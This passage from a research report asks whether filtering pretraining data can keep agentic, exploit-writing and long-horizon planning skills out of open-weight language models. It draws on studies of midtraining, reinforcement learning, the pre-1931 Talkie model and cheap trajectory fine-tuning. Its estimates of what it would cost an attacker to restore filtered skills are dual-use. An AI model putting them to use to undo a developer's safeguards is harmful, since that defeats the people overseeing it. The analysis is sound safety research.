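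The evidence on lost quality is mixed. The filtered biology models still performed worse than the unfiltered one after the longest attack on them, but the protein models caught up and lost little of their other abilities. For K3.1 Pro, delay and lost quality may both matter little, because Moonshot itself found that DeepSeek's open model was already at least as good at writing exploits.

### Filtering as publicity

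Some critics regard partial filtering as safetywashing, publicity that makes a product seem safer than it is. The coverage of K3.1 Pro partly supports this view. AsiaOne ran a headline announcing that Moonshot had curbed the model's hacking ability. It discussed the scores near the end of the article, mentioning that the model still outperformed its predecessor but not that it had scored more than twice as high. Someone who read only the headline could reasonably conclude that the new model was less dangerous than the old one.

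Maier defends the disclosure, though he thinks the effect was more modest than Moonshot's presentation suggests. He considers it unusual for a developer to publish results with and without a filter and to state the principle behind its release. He suggests asking other companies for the same comparison. Moonshot could have announced the filter and left out the score of 81% if it had wanted only good publicity.

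The numbers are useful whatever Moonshot's motives were, because they show critics how little the filter changed. They would be more useful if Moonshot published the test so that others could repeat it, and fine-tuned the released model to measure how quickly it regains the missing skill.

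## Which stage of training gives a model its agentic skills?

K3.1 Pro's improvement at writing exploits may have come largely from general agentic skill, which Moonshot's filter did not target. A pretraining filter can withhold only what a model would learn in pretraining, so its effect on agentic skills depends on whether the model learns to plan, use tools and correct errors from the general corpus, from the specialised data of midtraining, or from practice in reinforcement learning.

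### Tracing answers back to documents

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the pretraining documents that influenced individual answers. They asked two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 simple math questions each.

The exact way to measure a document's effect is to remove it, train the model again and see how the probability of the answer changes. Nobody can do that for millions of documents, so Ruis and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate the result without retraining. In simplified form, the influence of a document x is

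influence(x) ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

where θ stands for the trained weights, L is the model's error in predicting the document, and f is the log-probability of the answer. H describes how the total training error curves around θ. The term −H⁻¹∇L estimates how the weights would shift if the document counted slightly more in training, and ∇f converts that shift into a change in the answer's probability. Ruis and colleagues calculated this for a sample of five million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens.

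For 55% of the factual questions put to the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents included one that stated the answer. The figure was 30% for the larger model, whose questions were more obscure. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and zero, even though the sample contained answers to many of the individual steps. The influential documents for these questions instead showed how to do that kind of calculation. When a model worked out the slope of a line, for example, they included program code and textbook exercises that calculated slopes using different numbers.

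A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others, but most factual questions depended on separate sets of documents. Individual documents also had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

This makes reasoning harder to filter than the biology that O'Brien and colleagues filtered. Their filter found the documents that contained the facts, but a model that has learned a procedure can produce answers that no document contains, and it can learn the procedure from any text that demonstrates it. Among the 100 most influential documents for each slope question, Ruis and colleagues found 20 different ones that showed how to calculate a slope, and the rest of the sample may contain many more. Influence also did not carry over between different kinds of calculation, so each procedure seems to have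 its own sources, and an agent uses many procedures.

The study sampled only a small part of the corpus, so the models may have relied on rare documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the influential documents were clearly relevant and the pattern mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. The results also don't show that facts always come from fewer documents than reasoning does. In the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a slightly greater share of the total influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, perhaps because a model must see a fact several times to memorise it. Finally, the reasoning questions covered only arithmetic, slopes and linear equations, which are very different from planning.

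### Code in the corpus

Code was over-represented among the documents that most influenced mathematical answers. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where programmers help each other, appeared near the top of the influence rankings ten times as often as its share of the corpus would predict. Other code sources appeared there twice as often as their share would predict.

Earlier experiments had suggested that training on code improves more than programming ability. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), adding code to pretraining improved results on most reasoning tests, including many unrelated to code. A 2.6-billion-parameter model pretrained with code did better on these tests than a text-only model five times its size. *Plansformer* (2022) tested planning more directly by fine-tuning two models on the same block-stacking puzzles. The model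 pretrained on code produced valid plans 90% of the time, compared with 32% for the one pretrained on ordinary text. Some of that difference may come from the first model's familiarity with the puzzles' code-like notation.

One possible explanation is that the steps in a program are explicit. *Unlocking Reasoning Potential in Large Langauge Models by Scaling Code-form Planning* (2024) describes the traces of planning in ordinary text as ambiguous and hard to extract, and notes that code is far more common than written plans in pretraining corpora. A filter aimed at written plans would therefore miss most of the relevant material. Removing code would catch far more of it, but few developers would release a model that could not program.

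### Agentic midtraining

Code shows how a program works, but not how somebody found the right file, ran the tests, misread an error and tried again. Trajectories record these steps, and developers now train models on large numbers of them between pretraining and post-training.

*Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) is an early account of the method. Su, Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba trained an existing base model on about 200 billion tokens of agent data and related reasoning, then on another 100 billion tokens of longer, better examples. They argue that without this stage, post-training has to teach a model what agents do and how to do it well at the same time.

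Su and colleagues made most of their data from ordinary text because recording 300 billion tokens of real agent work would have been too expensive. A language model turned facts from web pages into questions that take several searches to answer. It then wrote a plan and a first tool call for each question, without running the tool. Another model discarded plans that were unlikely to find the necessary facts. Su and colleagues also added alternative actions to each step of existing trajectories, so that the model being trained would learn to choose between options and not just copy one path.

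The finished 30-billion-parameter model correctly answered 39.9% of the questions on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger open model, scored 30.0%, and OpenAI's research agent scored 51.5%. The models differ in too many ways for these scores to show how much midtraining contributed.

In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) isolated the effect of midtraining. They write that pretraining corpora usually contain "almost no agent interactions". They gave a 30-billion-parameter model 100 billion tokens of midtraining, mostly code repositories, proposed changes to software, edit histories and error logs. One version also included trajectories, which made up 10% to 15% of the mix. They then fine-tuned every version on the same 100 billion tokens, mostly of agent work. The table shows the percentage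 of real software problems each version fixed. The last column gives the average over six scaffolding programs on the same Python problems as the first column.

| Midtraining | Python | Several languages | Python, six scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 48.1 |
| Without trajectories | 60.5 | 57.1 | 49.9 |
| With trajectories | 63.5 | 59.6 | 59.8 |

Most of the gain came from the trajectories, and it was largest when the model used less familiar scaffolding. But the model without midtraining still solved nearly 60% of the Python problems in its usual scaffolding. Fine-tuning alone turned a base model trained on almost no examples of agents into a capable agent, although it took about 330 times as many tokens as the longest attack on the biology filter. Singhal and colleagues ran each comparison once and caution that differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

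A late stage made a much larger difference at the Russian company Yandex. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, its Alice AI Team (2026) ended pretraining with a separate stage of worked reasoning and agent trajectories. After identical fine-tuning, the model solved 54.2% of the Python problems with this stage and 31.0% without it. A version trained on the reasoning data but no tool use did much worse than a comparable model from Alibaba on most agent tests. Adding trajectories closed much of the gap and made later reinforcement learning steadier and more effective.

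Other developers report similar benefits. *SWE-Universe* (2026) found that scores on software tasks kept rising as a model was trained on more trajectories from real software problems. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) argues that some agentic abilities may be impossible to learn in post-training alone. NVIDIA's results make it doubtful that this is true of ordinary software repairs, but it could still be true of harder tasks. Midtraining on 280 billion tokens raised the score of NVIDIA's larger model from 11.7% to 15.7% on a test of long software projects.

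A developer who wanted a weak agent could leave agent trajectories out of every stage of training, and they are easier to recognise than planning in general. But even if nobody publishes trajectories, other people can make them from ordinary text and software. The Alice AI Team converted ordinary multi-step text into tool-use trajectories, and *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) starts with finished software and generates steps that might have produced it.

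### How reinforcement learning trains an agent

Midtraining teaches a model to imitate recorded steps, while reinforcement learning has it practise. Developers usually fine-tune the model on some demonstrations first, so that it can use the tools at all. They then repeat four steps:

1. Choose a task whose outcome a program can check. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a report on a small agentic model, describes building such tasks from code repositories, with a checker made from the original code and its tests.
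2. Have the model attempt the task several times. At each turn, the model receives the task and a record of what has happened so far, and chooses an action, such as running a search or editing a file. The result goes into the record, and the next turn begins. The attempt ends with a final answer or when the turns run out.
3. Give the attempt a reward of 1 if the checker accepts the outcome, and 0 otherwise.
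4. Adjust the weights so that the actions in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

A widely used algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) decides how strongly to adjust by comparing attempts at the same task. Attempt i, with reward r_i, gets the score

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where μ is the average reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The score applies to the whole attempt, so a useless step in a successful attempt also becomes more likely. Over many tasks this tends to even out, because useless steps turn up in failures too.

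If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. This is why the base model matters so much. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that problems slightly too hard for a model, where it most needs new methods, also give it no training signal. The paper proposes a curriculum to get around this.

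### Does practice create new ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With k = 1 it measures reliability. With a large k, it shows which problems are within reach at all. A model that succeeds on only 1% of attempts at a problem still has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128:

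1 − 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.72

Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had many. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

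Many researchers accept this view. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the limits of the base model remain "largely unbreached". But an ability in a base model may not have come from broad web text. Yue and colleagues mainly used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and researchers have suggested that these respond unusually well to reinforcement learning because of their midtraining. The Alice AI Team's base model solved 33% of the problems from a hard mathematics competition within 32 attempts before a late stage of training, and 97% after it.

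### Habits that make practice work

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, investigated why some models improve more than others from reinforcement learning. They gave a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with about three billion parameters, the same training on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Both models did poorly at first. By the end of training, Qwen scored about 60% and Llama about 30%.

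Qwen started out showing more of four habits than Llama did: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits before repeating the practice, and it then matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well if they showed the habits. Text of the same length without the habits did not help, so longer answers alone did not explain the improvement.

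Llama also reached Qwen's level after continued pretraining on web pages about mathematics that were selected and rewritten to bring out the habits. The general corpus can therefore affect how much a model later learns from practice, which suggests that a developer could weaken an agent by removing text in which people check their work and change course. An outsider might undo this by training the model on examples of the missing habits. In the same experiments, such examples were easy to produce and worked even when they were wrong.

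### Building procedures from parts

Several newer studies challenge the claim that practice adds nothing new. The researchers controlled the pretraining data so that they knew what each model had already been trained on. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a small model on an artificial language with rules for replacing strings of letters. One rule might shorten "ae" to "c" and another "bc" to "a". The model then practised reducing long strings to a single letter, with a limit on the length of its output. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more output than the limit allowed.

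The model learned to combine rules, for example by shortening "bae" directly to "a", a kind of step its pretraining had never included. Before practice, it had solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. The same effect appeared in a Qwen model with four billion parameters, which learned to simplify logical circuits by combining several steps into one.

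The small model combined rules well only if its pretraining data contained long runs of shortening steps. It learned far fewer combinations when the same number of steps was scattered among other material. A filter that removed long worked sequences might therefore make later practice less effective, even if it left the individual steps in place.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found that each side of the dispute is right under some conditions. They pretrained models on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. Further practice on problems of that length only made the models more reliable. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, also extended their ability to solve longer ones.

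They then tested how much pretraining data from an unfamiliar setting a model needs before it can apply a skill there. The models learned long problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but only the simplest problems in another, such as teachers in a school. If the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning could not carry the skill over. At 1%, the skill carried over even to problems with 20 operations.

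This is encouraging for filtering, but the threshold is hard to meet. Suppose that text about the places where agents work, such as command lines and software repositories, makes up 10% of a corpus. A filter that removed 90% of that text and nothing else would leave it at 1.1% of the remaining corpus, which was enough for practice to work in this experiment. Removing 98% would leave 0.2%, which is between the levels that Zhang and colleagues tested. Their models had only 100 million parameters and were trained on only 10 billion tokens. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be as much text as their models' entire training data, and nobody knows whether the share or the absolute amount matters.

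In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a one-billion-parameter model at different points in its pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, it raised accuracy on school mathematics from about 2% to 18%, although some runs at this stage failed. It also increased the number of problems the model could solve within 32 attempts. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues had reported appeared only when the model first learned from demonstrations. On harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens of math-rich text to pretraining made reinforcement learning more effective, but making the model four times larger barely helped. Removing targeted text may therefore make reinforcement learning less effective to a similar degree.

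### The dispute in agents

These experiments concern mathematics and puzzles, where a model works alone. An agent also receives new information at each turn, and may need the result of one search to decide what to search for next. Repeated attempts with only one search each cannot replace that second search. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore varied both the number of attempts and the number of turns in each. They took a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that could already follow instructions, and trained one copy by reinforcement learning and another on expert demonstrations of the same 200 problems.

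On 100 questions that required two dependent searches, the original model solved 77 at least once in 64 attempts. A copy trained through practice solved 81, and a copy trained to imitate experts solved 73. Zhai and colleagues conclude that practice gives agents new capabilities, but the evidence for that is weak because the improvement consists of five questions gained and one lost. If practice had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a fifth of the time. The difference between practice and imitation is larger, with nine questions solved only after practice and one only after imitation.

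The paper's own analysis also supports a modest reading of what the training added. The trained agent used much the same search strategies as before but more often chose ones that led to a correct answer. Most of the improvement came from how it used the information it found.

The result also doesn't mean that demonstrations generally narrow an agent's abilities. It came from only 200 examples, whereas Singhal and colleagues got large gains from billions of tokens of varied trajectories. Bansal and colleagues found that imitation with about 23 solutions to each problem, instead of one, beat reinforcement learning when the models had 32 attempts.

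### What a filter would have to remove

If Yue and colleagues are right, an agent's skills are already latent in its base model, and reinforcement learning makes them reliable. Withholding those skills would then mean removing the data that produced them. For skills that come from the general corpus, that data includes code, mathematics, repair guides and discussions of what went wrong, and the filter would have to catch nearly all of it. Reducing a model's success rate from 20% to 1% would be a large effect by most measures, but reinforcement learning could still build on the remaining successes.

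If midtraining and post-training install most of the skill, a filter on the main corpus acts at the wrong stage, because that corpus contains hardly any agent trajectories to remove. The developer could also leave trajectories out of the later stages, which would make the released model a poorer agent, but a buyer could then train the model on them. NVIDIA's results suggest that a good general model needs only this training to gain agentic skills.

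The controlled studies fit best with a position between these. Pretraining supplies parts, such as individual steps, short sequences and the habit of checking, and later training assembles them. The best case for filtering is that practice failed when some of the parts were almost completely absent. But the filter must keep out parts that have many ordinary uses, and an attacker need only restore enough of them for practice to start working. Llama gained little from practice until Gandhi and colleagues showed it examples of the right habits. It is less clear whether a few examples would also be enough for a model that had never seen modern software. Researchers have begun to test this with a model trained only on text from before 1931.

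## Can agentic skills be added to a model that never saw them?

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) built Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, to study how far language models can generalise beyond their training data. Programming languages and software did not exist yet, so Talkie's training data lacks far more than any realistic filter would remove. An outside researcher has since fine-tuned Talkie as a coding agent, which is the closest anyone has come to testing whether agentic skills can be added to a model that never saw them.

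### Programming from examples in the prompt

Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Levine and colleagues also trained a second model with the same architecture and amount of compute on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages.

They tested several such pairs of models of different sizes on HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions. Each prompt included a few finished functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The models trained on old text did far worse than the web models, although they improved slowly with scale. Their correct answers were all either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt showed a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along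 the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

Supplying the missing material in the prompt worked much better for biology than for programming. A passage can contain the answer to a biology question, but a handful of programs in the prompt did not teach Talkie to program. Filtering may therefore withhold skills more effectively than facts from an attacker who can only write prompts. An attacker with the weights can also fine-tune the model.

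### Turning both models into coding agents

Ricardo Olmedo, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems who publishes models as ricdomolm, fine-tuned both twins. According to *talkie-1930-coder*, Olmedo trained Talkie on 100,000 trajectories from SWE-smith, a system that plants bugs in working software and records a capable model repairing them. The same training on the web twin produced *talkie-web-coder*.

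The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks drawn from problems that people reported in popular Python projects. An agent receives the report and the code, and must change the code so that the failing tests pass and no others break. ricdomolm used 446 of the tasks and ran each agent several times.

| | Talkie | Web twin |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in each run | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 31, 23, 23 |
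| Average number of tasks | 20.0 | 25.7 |
| Average share of tasks | 4.48% | 5.75% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 3.1 tasks | 4.6 tasks |

The web twin solved about six more tasks on average, but most of that lead comes from a single run. Its other two runs only equalled Talkie's best two. Randomly reassigning the eight results between the two models would give the web twin a lead this large about one time in nine. The results are therefore compatible with no difference between the models, but also with the web twin being able to solve 50% more tasks than Talkie.

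Repeating the runs measures only how much an agent's behavior varies randomly from one run to the next. Because ricdomolm published only one fine-tuned version of each model, nobody knows how much the scores would change if the training were repeated.

### The case that withholding failed

Before this training, Talkie could barely write a line of Python. Afterwards, it could sometimes navigate an unfamiliar software project, find a bug and fix it. Very little of this agentic skill can have come from the pretraining corpus.

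The training was also small compared with pretraining. The trajectories in an earlier dataset of Olmedo's averaged about 14,000 tokens. If Talkie's were about as long, it trained on roughly 1.4 billion tokens, or 0.5% as many as in pretraining. Training on that many tokens takes about 110 exaFLOPs by the six-operations rule, eight times as much as the longest attack on the biology filter. It would cost about $360 on an H100 running at a third of its top speed and rented at $4 an hour.

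Talkie also had a handicap unrelated to computing, because all its text came from scans of printed pages, and the software that converts scans to text makes many mistakes. In separate experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary scans of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie did worse than its twin on general tests even when they left out questions that made no sense in 1930. Scanning errors may therefore explain some of the six-task gap, in which case the lack of computing text mattered even less than it appears from the scores.

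Talkie may have learned something about modern times from its training data. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove documents with signs of a later date, but some got through. Talkie knows about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. A few of the documents that got through could also have mentioned computers.

Large-scale leakage is unlikely, however. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well several historical models predict text from before and after their cutoff dates. Talkie's error was 41% higher on the later text, compared with 30% for that project's own base model. A model that had read a lot of later material would probably show a smaller increase. A few stray documents would not noticeably change this average, but Talkie's poor results on HumanEval make it doubtful that it learned any useful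 amount of programming from them.

### Two scores near the floor

The near tie is much weaker evidence about skilled agents, because both models failed about 95% of the tasks. Two agents that can solve only the easiest problems may get similar scores even if one has far more potential.

These scores are low compared with those of other small models. In *mini-coder*, Olmedo (2025) fine-tuned two modern models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family on 400,000 SWE-smith trajectories. The one with 1.7 billion parameters solved 18.6% of SWE-bench Verified, and the one with 4 billion solved 26.8%. Another version of the 4-billion-parameter model solved 4.0% without any of this training. So after training on 100,000 trajectories, Talkie and its twin scored roughly the same as an ordinary model a third of their size that had no such training.

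The web twin is therefore a poor stand-in for the models that developers would want to filter. It was trained on general web pages, which include some code, but had none of the concentrated training on code and mathematics that companies now give their models. Even with 100 attempts per problem, the web models solved fewer than a third of HumanEval, so the comparison is between a model with no knowledge of programming and one with little.

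This suggests that the agents may instead have tied because both learned nearly everything they could do from the trajectories, and neither corpus contributed much. ricdomolm trained the models to predict only the agent's own messages, but those messages contain a lot of Python, along with commands and explanations of what went wrong. The files and error messages remained in the context. The trajectories therefore trained Talkie in programming as well as in acting as an agent.

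A later experiment shows that a model can learn from such material alone. In *SWE-PreTrain*, Chai (2026) trained models from scratch on records of coding agents at work, with no general pretraining. A model with 22.8 million parameters, not counting those that store its vocabulary, solved 3 of 91 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and one with 905 million solved 34.

The 91 tasks may be easier than the rest, so 34 out of 91 can't be compared directly with Talkie's 4.48%. But even if the larger model failed every other task, it would have solved 6.8% of the full set, more than either of the much bigger Talkie agents. Low scores like theirs are therefore weak evidence of how much a general corpus contributes. Chai's result also counts against filtering, because someone with enough trajectories can build a modest coding agent without a pretrained model. It doesn't show that this would work for an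 agent that needs broad knowledge.

A better test would fine-tune both twins on growing numbers of trajectories until each could solve, say, 30% of the tasks, then compare how many trajectories each needed. If Talkie needed ten times as many, withholding a subject would have real value at that level of skill, even though the two look similar at 5%. No one appears to have published such a test. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to train a successor at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and estimated that they could find more than a trillion tokens of historical text for later models. A stronger model trained on historical text, paired with an equally strong modern one, would make it easier to compare agents that solve more than a few percent of the tasks.

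### Seventy-eight examples

Ordinary models need far less training to become better agents. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used only 78 examples. Sixty started from requests collected from professional developers and researchers, and 18 from requests selected from a set that GPT-5 wrote based on real changes to software. People worked through each request with an AI agent, and the researchers recorded everything from the first instruction to the finished result. The records averaged 42,400 tokens and totaled about 3.3 million.

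Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a large open-weight model from Z.AI, on a small set of demonstrations. This raised its score on AgencyBench, a set of long software and research tasks, from 45.1% to 73.5%. The new score was 53.7% higher, in relative terms, than that of a model trained on 10,000 other examples. The researchers conclude that autonomy comes from carefully chosen demonstrations rather than large amounts of data.

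That conclusion goes too far, because GLM-4.5 could already write programs, use tools and finish nearly half of the work before it saw any of the 78 examples. The examples are about as long as thirty novels, which is too little text to teach several programming languages, the use of a command line and the methods of scientific research to a model that knows none of them. A capable model can learn from them how to coordinate skills it already has over a long task. This is elicitation, which means bringing out an ability that is already present.

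The same pattern appears in smaller models. In *Qwen3.5-4B SWE-bench Trajectory SFT*, AxiaoDBL raised a recent Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 10.2 points by fine-tuning it on 3,093 carefully filtered trajectories. The table shows these results alongside Talkie's, with AgencyBench scores in the first row and SWE-bench Verified scores in the others.

| Starting model | Examples | Score before | Score after |
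|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 (Xiao and colleagues) | 78 | 45.1% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion (AxiaoDBL) | 3,093 | 44.8% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion (Olmedo) | 400,000 | 4.0% | 26.8% |
| Talkie, 13 billion (ricdomolm) | 100,000 | Not reported | 4.5% |

The models that started out strong gained a lot from a few examples, while the weak ones needed many more. The examples and training methods also differed, so the table can't show how much extra data makes up for less prior skill. But the results are consistent with the premise that adding a missing ability takes more effort than bringing out a hidden one. If 78 examples had made Talkie a good agent, that would have been strong evidence against the premise.

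### When a missing skill is only a formatting error

A low score before fine-tuning does not always mean that a skill is missing. Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, worked with an 8-billion-parameter model that solved almost none of the tasks in SWE-bench. Reading its trajectories, he found that it kept misspelling function names when it called tools, then abandoned sensible approaches because the calls had failed. He changed the software around the model to match each misspelled name to the nearest real one, and the score rose to 7%. Closing the tags that the model left open raised it to 14%, and further repairs of this kind raised it to 24%, close to GPT-4o's score with the scaffolding of the time.

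A developer who filtered out agentic data and then measured a score of zero could therefore be badly misled. The model might lack the skill, or it might have most of the skill but fail because it gets the format wrong. Fine-tuning on a few trajectories, or a better tool, would fix the format problem almost immediately.

Dettmers also found that models needed far less data to learn to search code than to edit it. With 500 examples of finding a function from a description, models of this size became almost as good as the leading models at searching code. Editing needed many more examples, covering many kinds of bug, because the changes have to be exact. For searching, the models may have mostly used abilities they already had, whereas they had to learn precise editing.

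Olmedo's results suggest that training can teach a model something new while also correcting its use of tools. The ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 25.1% of the tasks at least once in 100 attempts before training on the trajectories, and 60.2% afterward. Making existing successes more reliable cannot explain this increase, so the model probably learned something new from the trajectories. But Qwen, unlike Talkie, had already learned to program.

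### What it costs to train an agent

Dettmers later helped to build SERA, a coding agent designed to be cheap to train. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) start with an ordinary software project, which need not contain known bugs. They pick a function at random and tell a capable model, the teacher, that something is wrong with that function. The teacher looks through the code and makes a change. The researchers then use a second prompt to turn this change into a written request, which the teacher tries to carry out without seeing what it did the first time.

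Normally, researchers would run tests to check the result, which means preparing a working test environment for every project. Shen and colleagues only compare the two sets of changes:

r = lines that appear in both changes / lines in the first change

They might keep a trajectory if r is at least 0.5, for example. At the scales they tried, stricter checking made little difference to the finished agent. They argue that even a trajectory whose final change is wrong is useful, because it shows how to interpret a request, explore a project and turn an intention into code. Incorrect examples also worked in the earlier experiments on habits such as backtracking.

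The method produced a 32-billion-parameter agent that solved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified when it could read 32,000 tokens at a time, and 54.2% with twice that. Shen and colleagues report the following costs, which include both making the data and training on it:

| Result | Cost |
|---|---|
| Matching the teacher on one chosen software project, with about 8,000 trajectories | $1,300 |
| Beating earlier agents whose data, method and code were all public | $2,000 |
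| Matching Devstral-Small-2, a strong open-weight coding agent | $9,000 |

They estimate that reaching the same performance with reinforcement learning would cost 26 times as much, and with SWE-smith's method 57 times as much.

These are the costs of training a model that already knows how to program, so we can't use them to estimate what it would take to make Talkie equally good. They are closer to what an attacker would pay if a developer removed only agent trajectories from an otherwise ordinary model's training data. That model could still program competently, and a few thousand dollars might be enough to turn it into a useful agent. Nobody has tested this on a model whose developer had deliberately filtered out agent trajectories.

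For coding, at least, an attacker may be able to avoid the largest expense, which is generating the training trajectories. Shen and colleagues estimate that a SWE-smith trajectory made with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet costs about $0.52, so 100,000 of them would cost about $52,000. But Olmedo put all 400,000 trajectories for the Qwen agents online, and Shen and colleagues released another 200,000.

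Another limit is that trajectories have to come from an agent that can do the task. Shen and colleagues note that a student seldom gets far beyond its teacher. If a developer withheld agentic skills from a model that was otherwise better than any available agent, an attacker would have no teacher from which to copy the missing level of skill. But the attacker could still use the best available agent as a teacher, including closed agents that companies sell access to. SWE-smith, for example, trained SWE-agent-LM-32B on 5,000 trajectories generated with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After imitating the best available teacher, the model would also succeed often enough for the attacker to continue with reinforcement learning.

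## Could filtering withhold long-horizon planning?

Long-horizon planning would be hard to filter out by keyword. Biology has technical terms that a keyword list can catch, but the words that signal planning, such as "first", "before" and "instead", appear in almost every long document. A developer would have to choose kinds of document that seem likely to teach planning, remove them, and hope that a model could not learn it just as well from the rest. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

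### What a filter could target

Project plans are the obvious documents to filter out, and a classifier could recognise many schedules, grant proposals, tenders and business plans by their layout. A model trained without them would probably be worse at everyday jobs such as drafting a dissertation timetable, but it would still learn to put steps in order from recipes, lesson plans and assembly instructions. Most project plans also record only what somebody intended, not what went wrong or how the plan changed, so they may teach a model little about revising a plan.

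Strategy writing includes military history, business case studies, political memoirs and commentary on chess games. It covers skills that a developer worried about loss of control might most want to withhold, such as pursuing a goal for years against opponents who respond. But much of the writing in history, politics and economics describes people doing this. A memoir of an election campaign also overlaps with newspaper reports of the campaign and with novels about similar ones. A filter would therefore have to remove a large part of the humanities to keep a model from learning the same lessons from other texts.

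Code histories, such as edit records, bug reports and code reviews, come closer to showing planning, because they record what somebody tried, why it failed and what they did next. Many are on a few large websites in standard formats, so a developer could remove them by source. The model would then be worse at debugging, and the filter might withhold little else. In NVIDIA's experiment, midtraining on code and its history without trajectories made little difference to the finished agent. However, all the models later trained on a lot of agent data, which may have taught them whatever the histories would have.

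Agent trajectories are much easier to identify because the model's messages alternate with output from tools, and software can detect that pattern without judging the content. Removing these trajectories would make the model worse at using tools but would take away little of its knowledge of the world. General text contains few of them, though. Developers deliberately add most of them at later stages, so withholding them mainly means not adding them.

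### What a long task requires

Long tasks may not need a separate skill at all. As in the example of a 20-step exploit, suppose each step succeeds independently with probability p and a single mistake ruins the task. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability

P(n) = pⁿ

Setting this to 0.5 gives H, the length of task that the model completes half the time:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

H is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 steps at 99.9%. The model can complete tasks ten times as long because it makes a tenth as many mistakes, without having learned anything specific to long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and point out that ever smaller gains in step accuracy can produce exponential growth in the length of tasks a model can complete.

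In principle, this sensitivity could help a developer. A slight loss of reliability would make long tasks much harder but barely affect chatbot users, since models with 99% and 99.9% reliability would look almost the same on one-step requests. But an attacker would have to regain only 0.9 percentage points per step, and any training that reduces mistakes would help. The formula also gives no way to find text whose removal would make a model slightly less reliable at everything, and a developer who wanted that effect could release a smaller model instead.

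Real agents depart from the formula in two ways. Their steps are not independent, since misreading the request at the start can spoil everything that follows. They also correct some of their mistakes. If an agent repairs a share c of its errors, only the rest can ruin the task, and for small error rates

H ≈ 0.69 / ((1 − p)(1 − c))

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If it repairs nine out of ten mistakes, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. This makes error correction the most valuable part of planning to withhold. It is also hard to filter out of the data, because people check and correct their work in many kinds of writing, and Gandhi and colleagues found that a model could learn these habits from examples that are easy to produce.

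### How long are the tasks that agents can finish?

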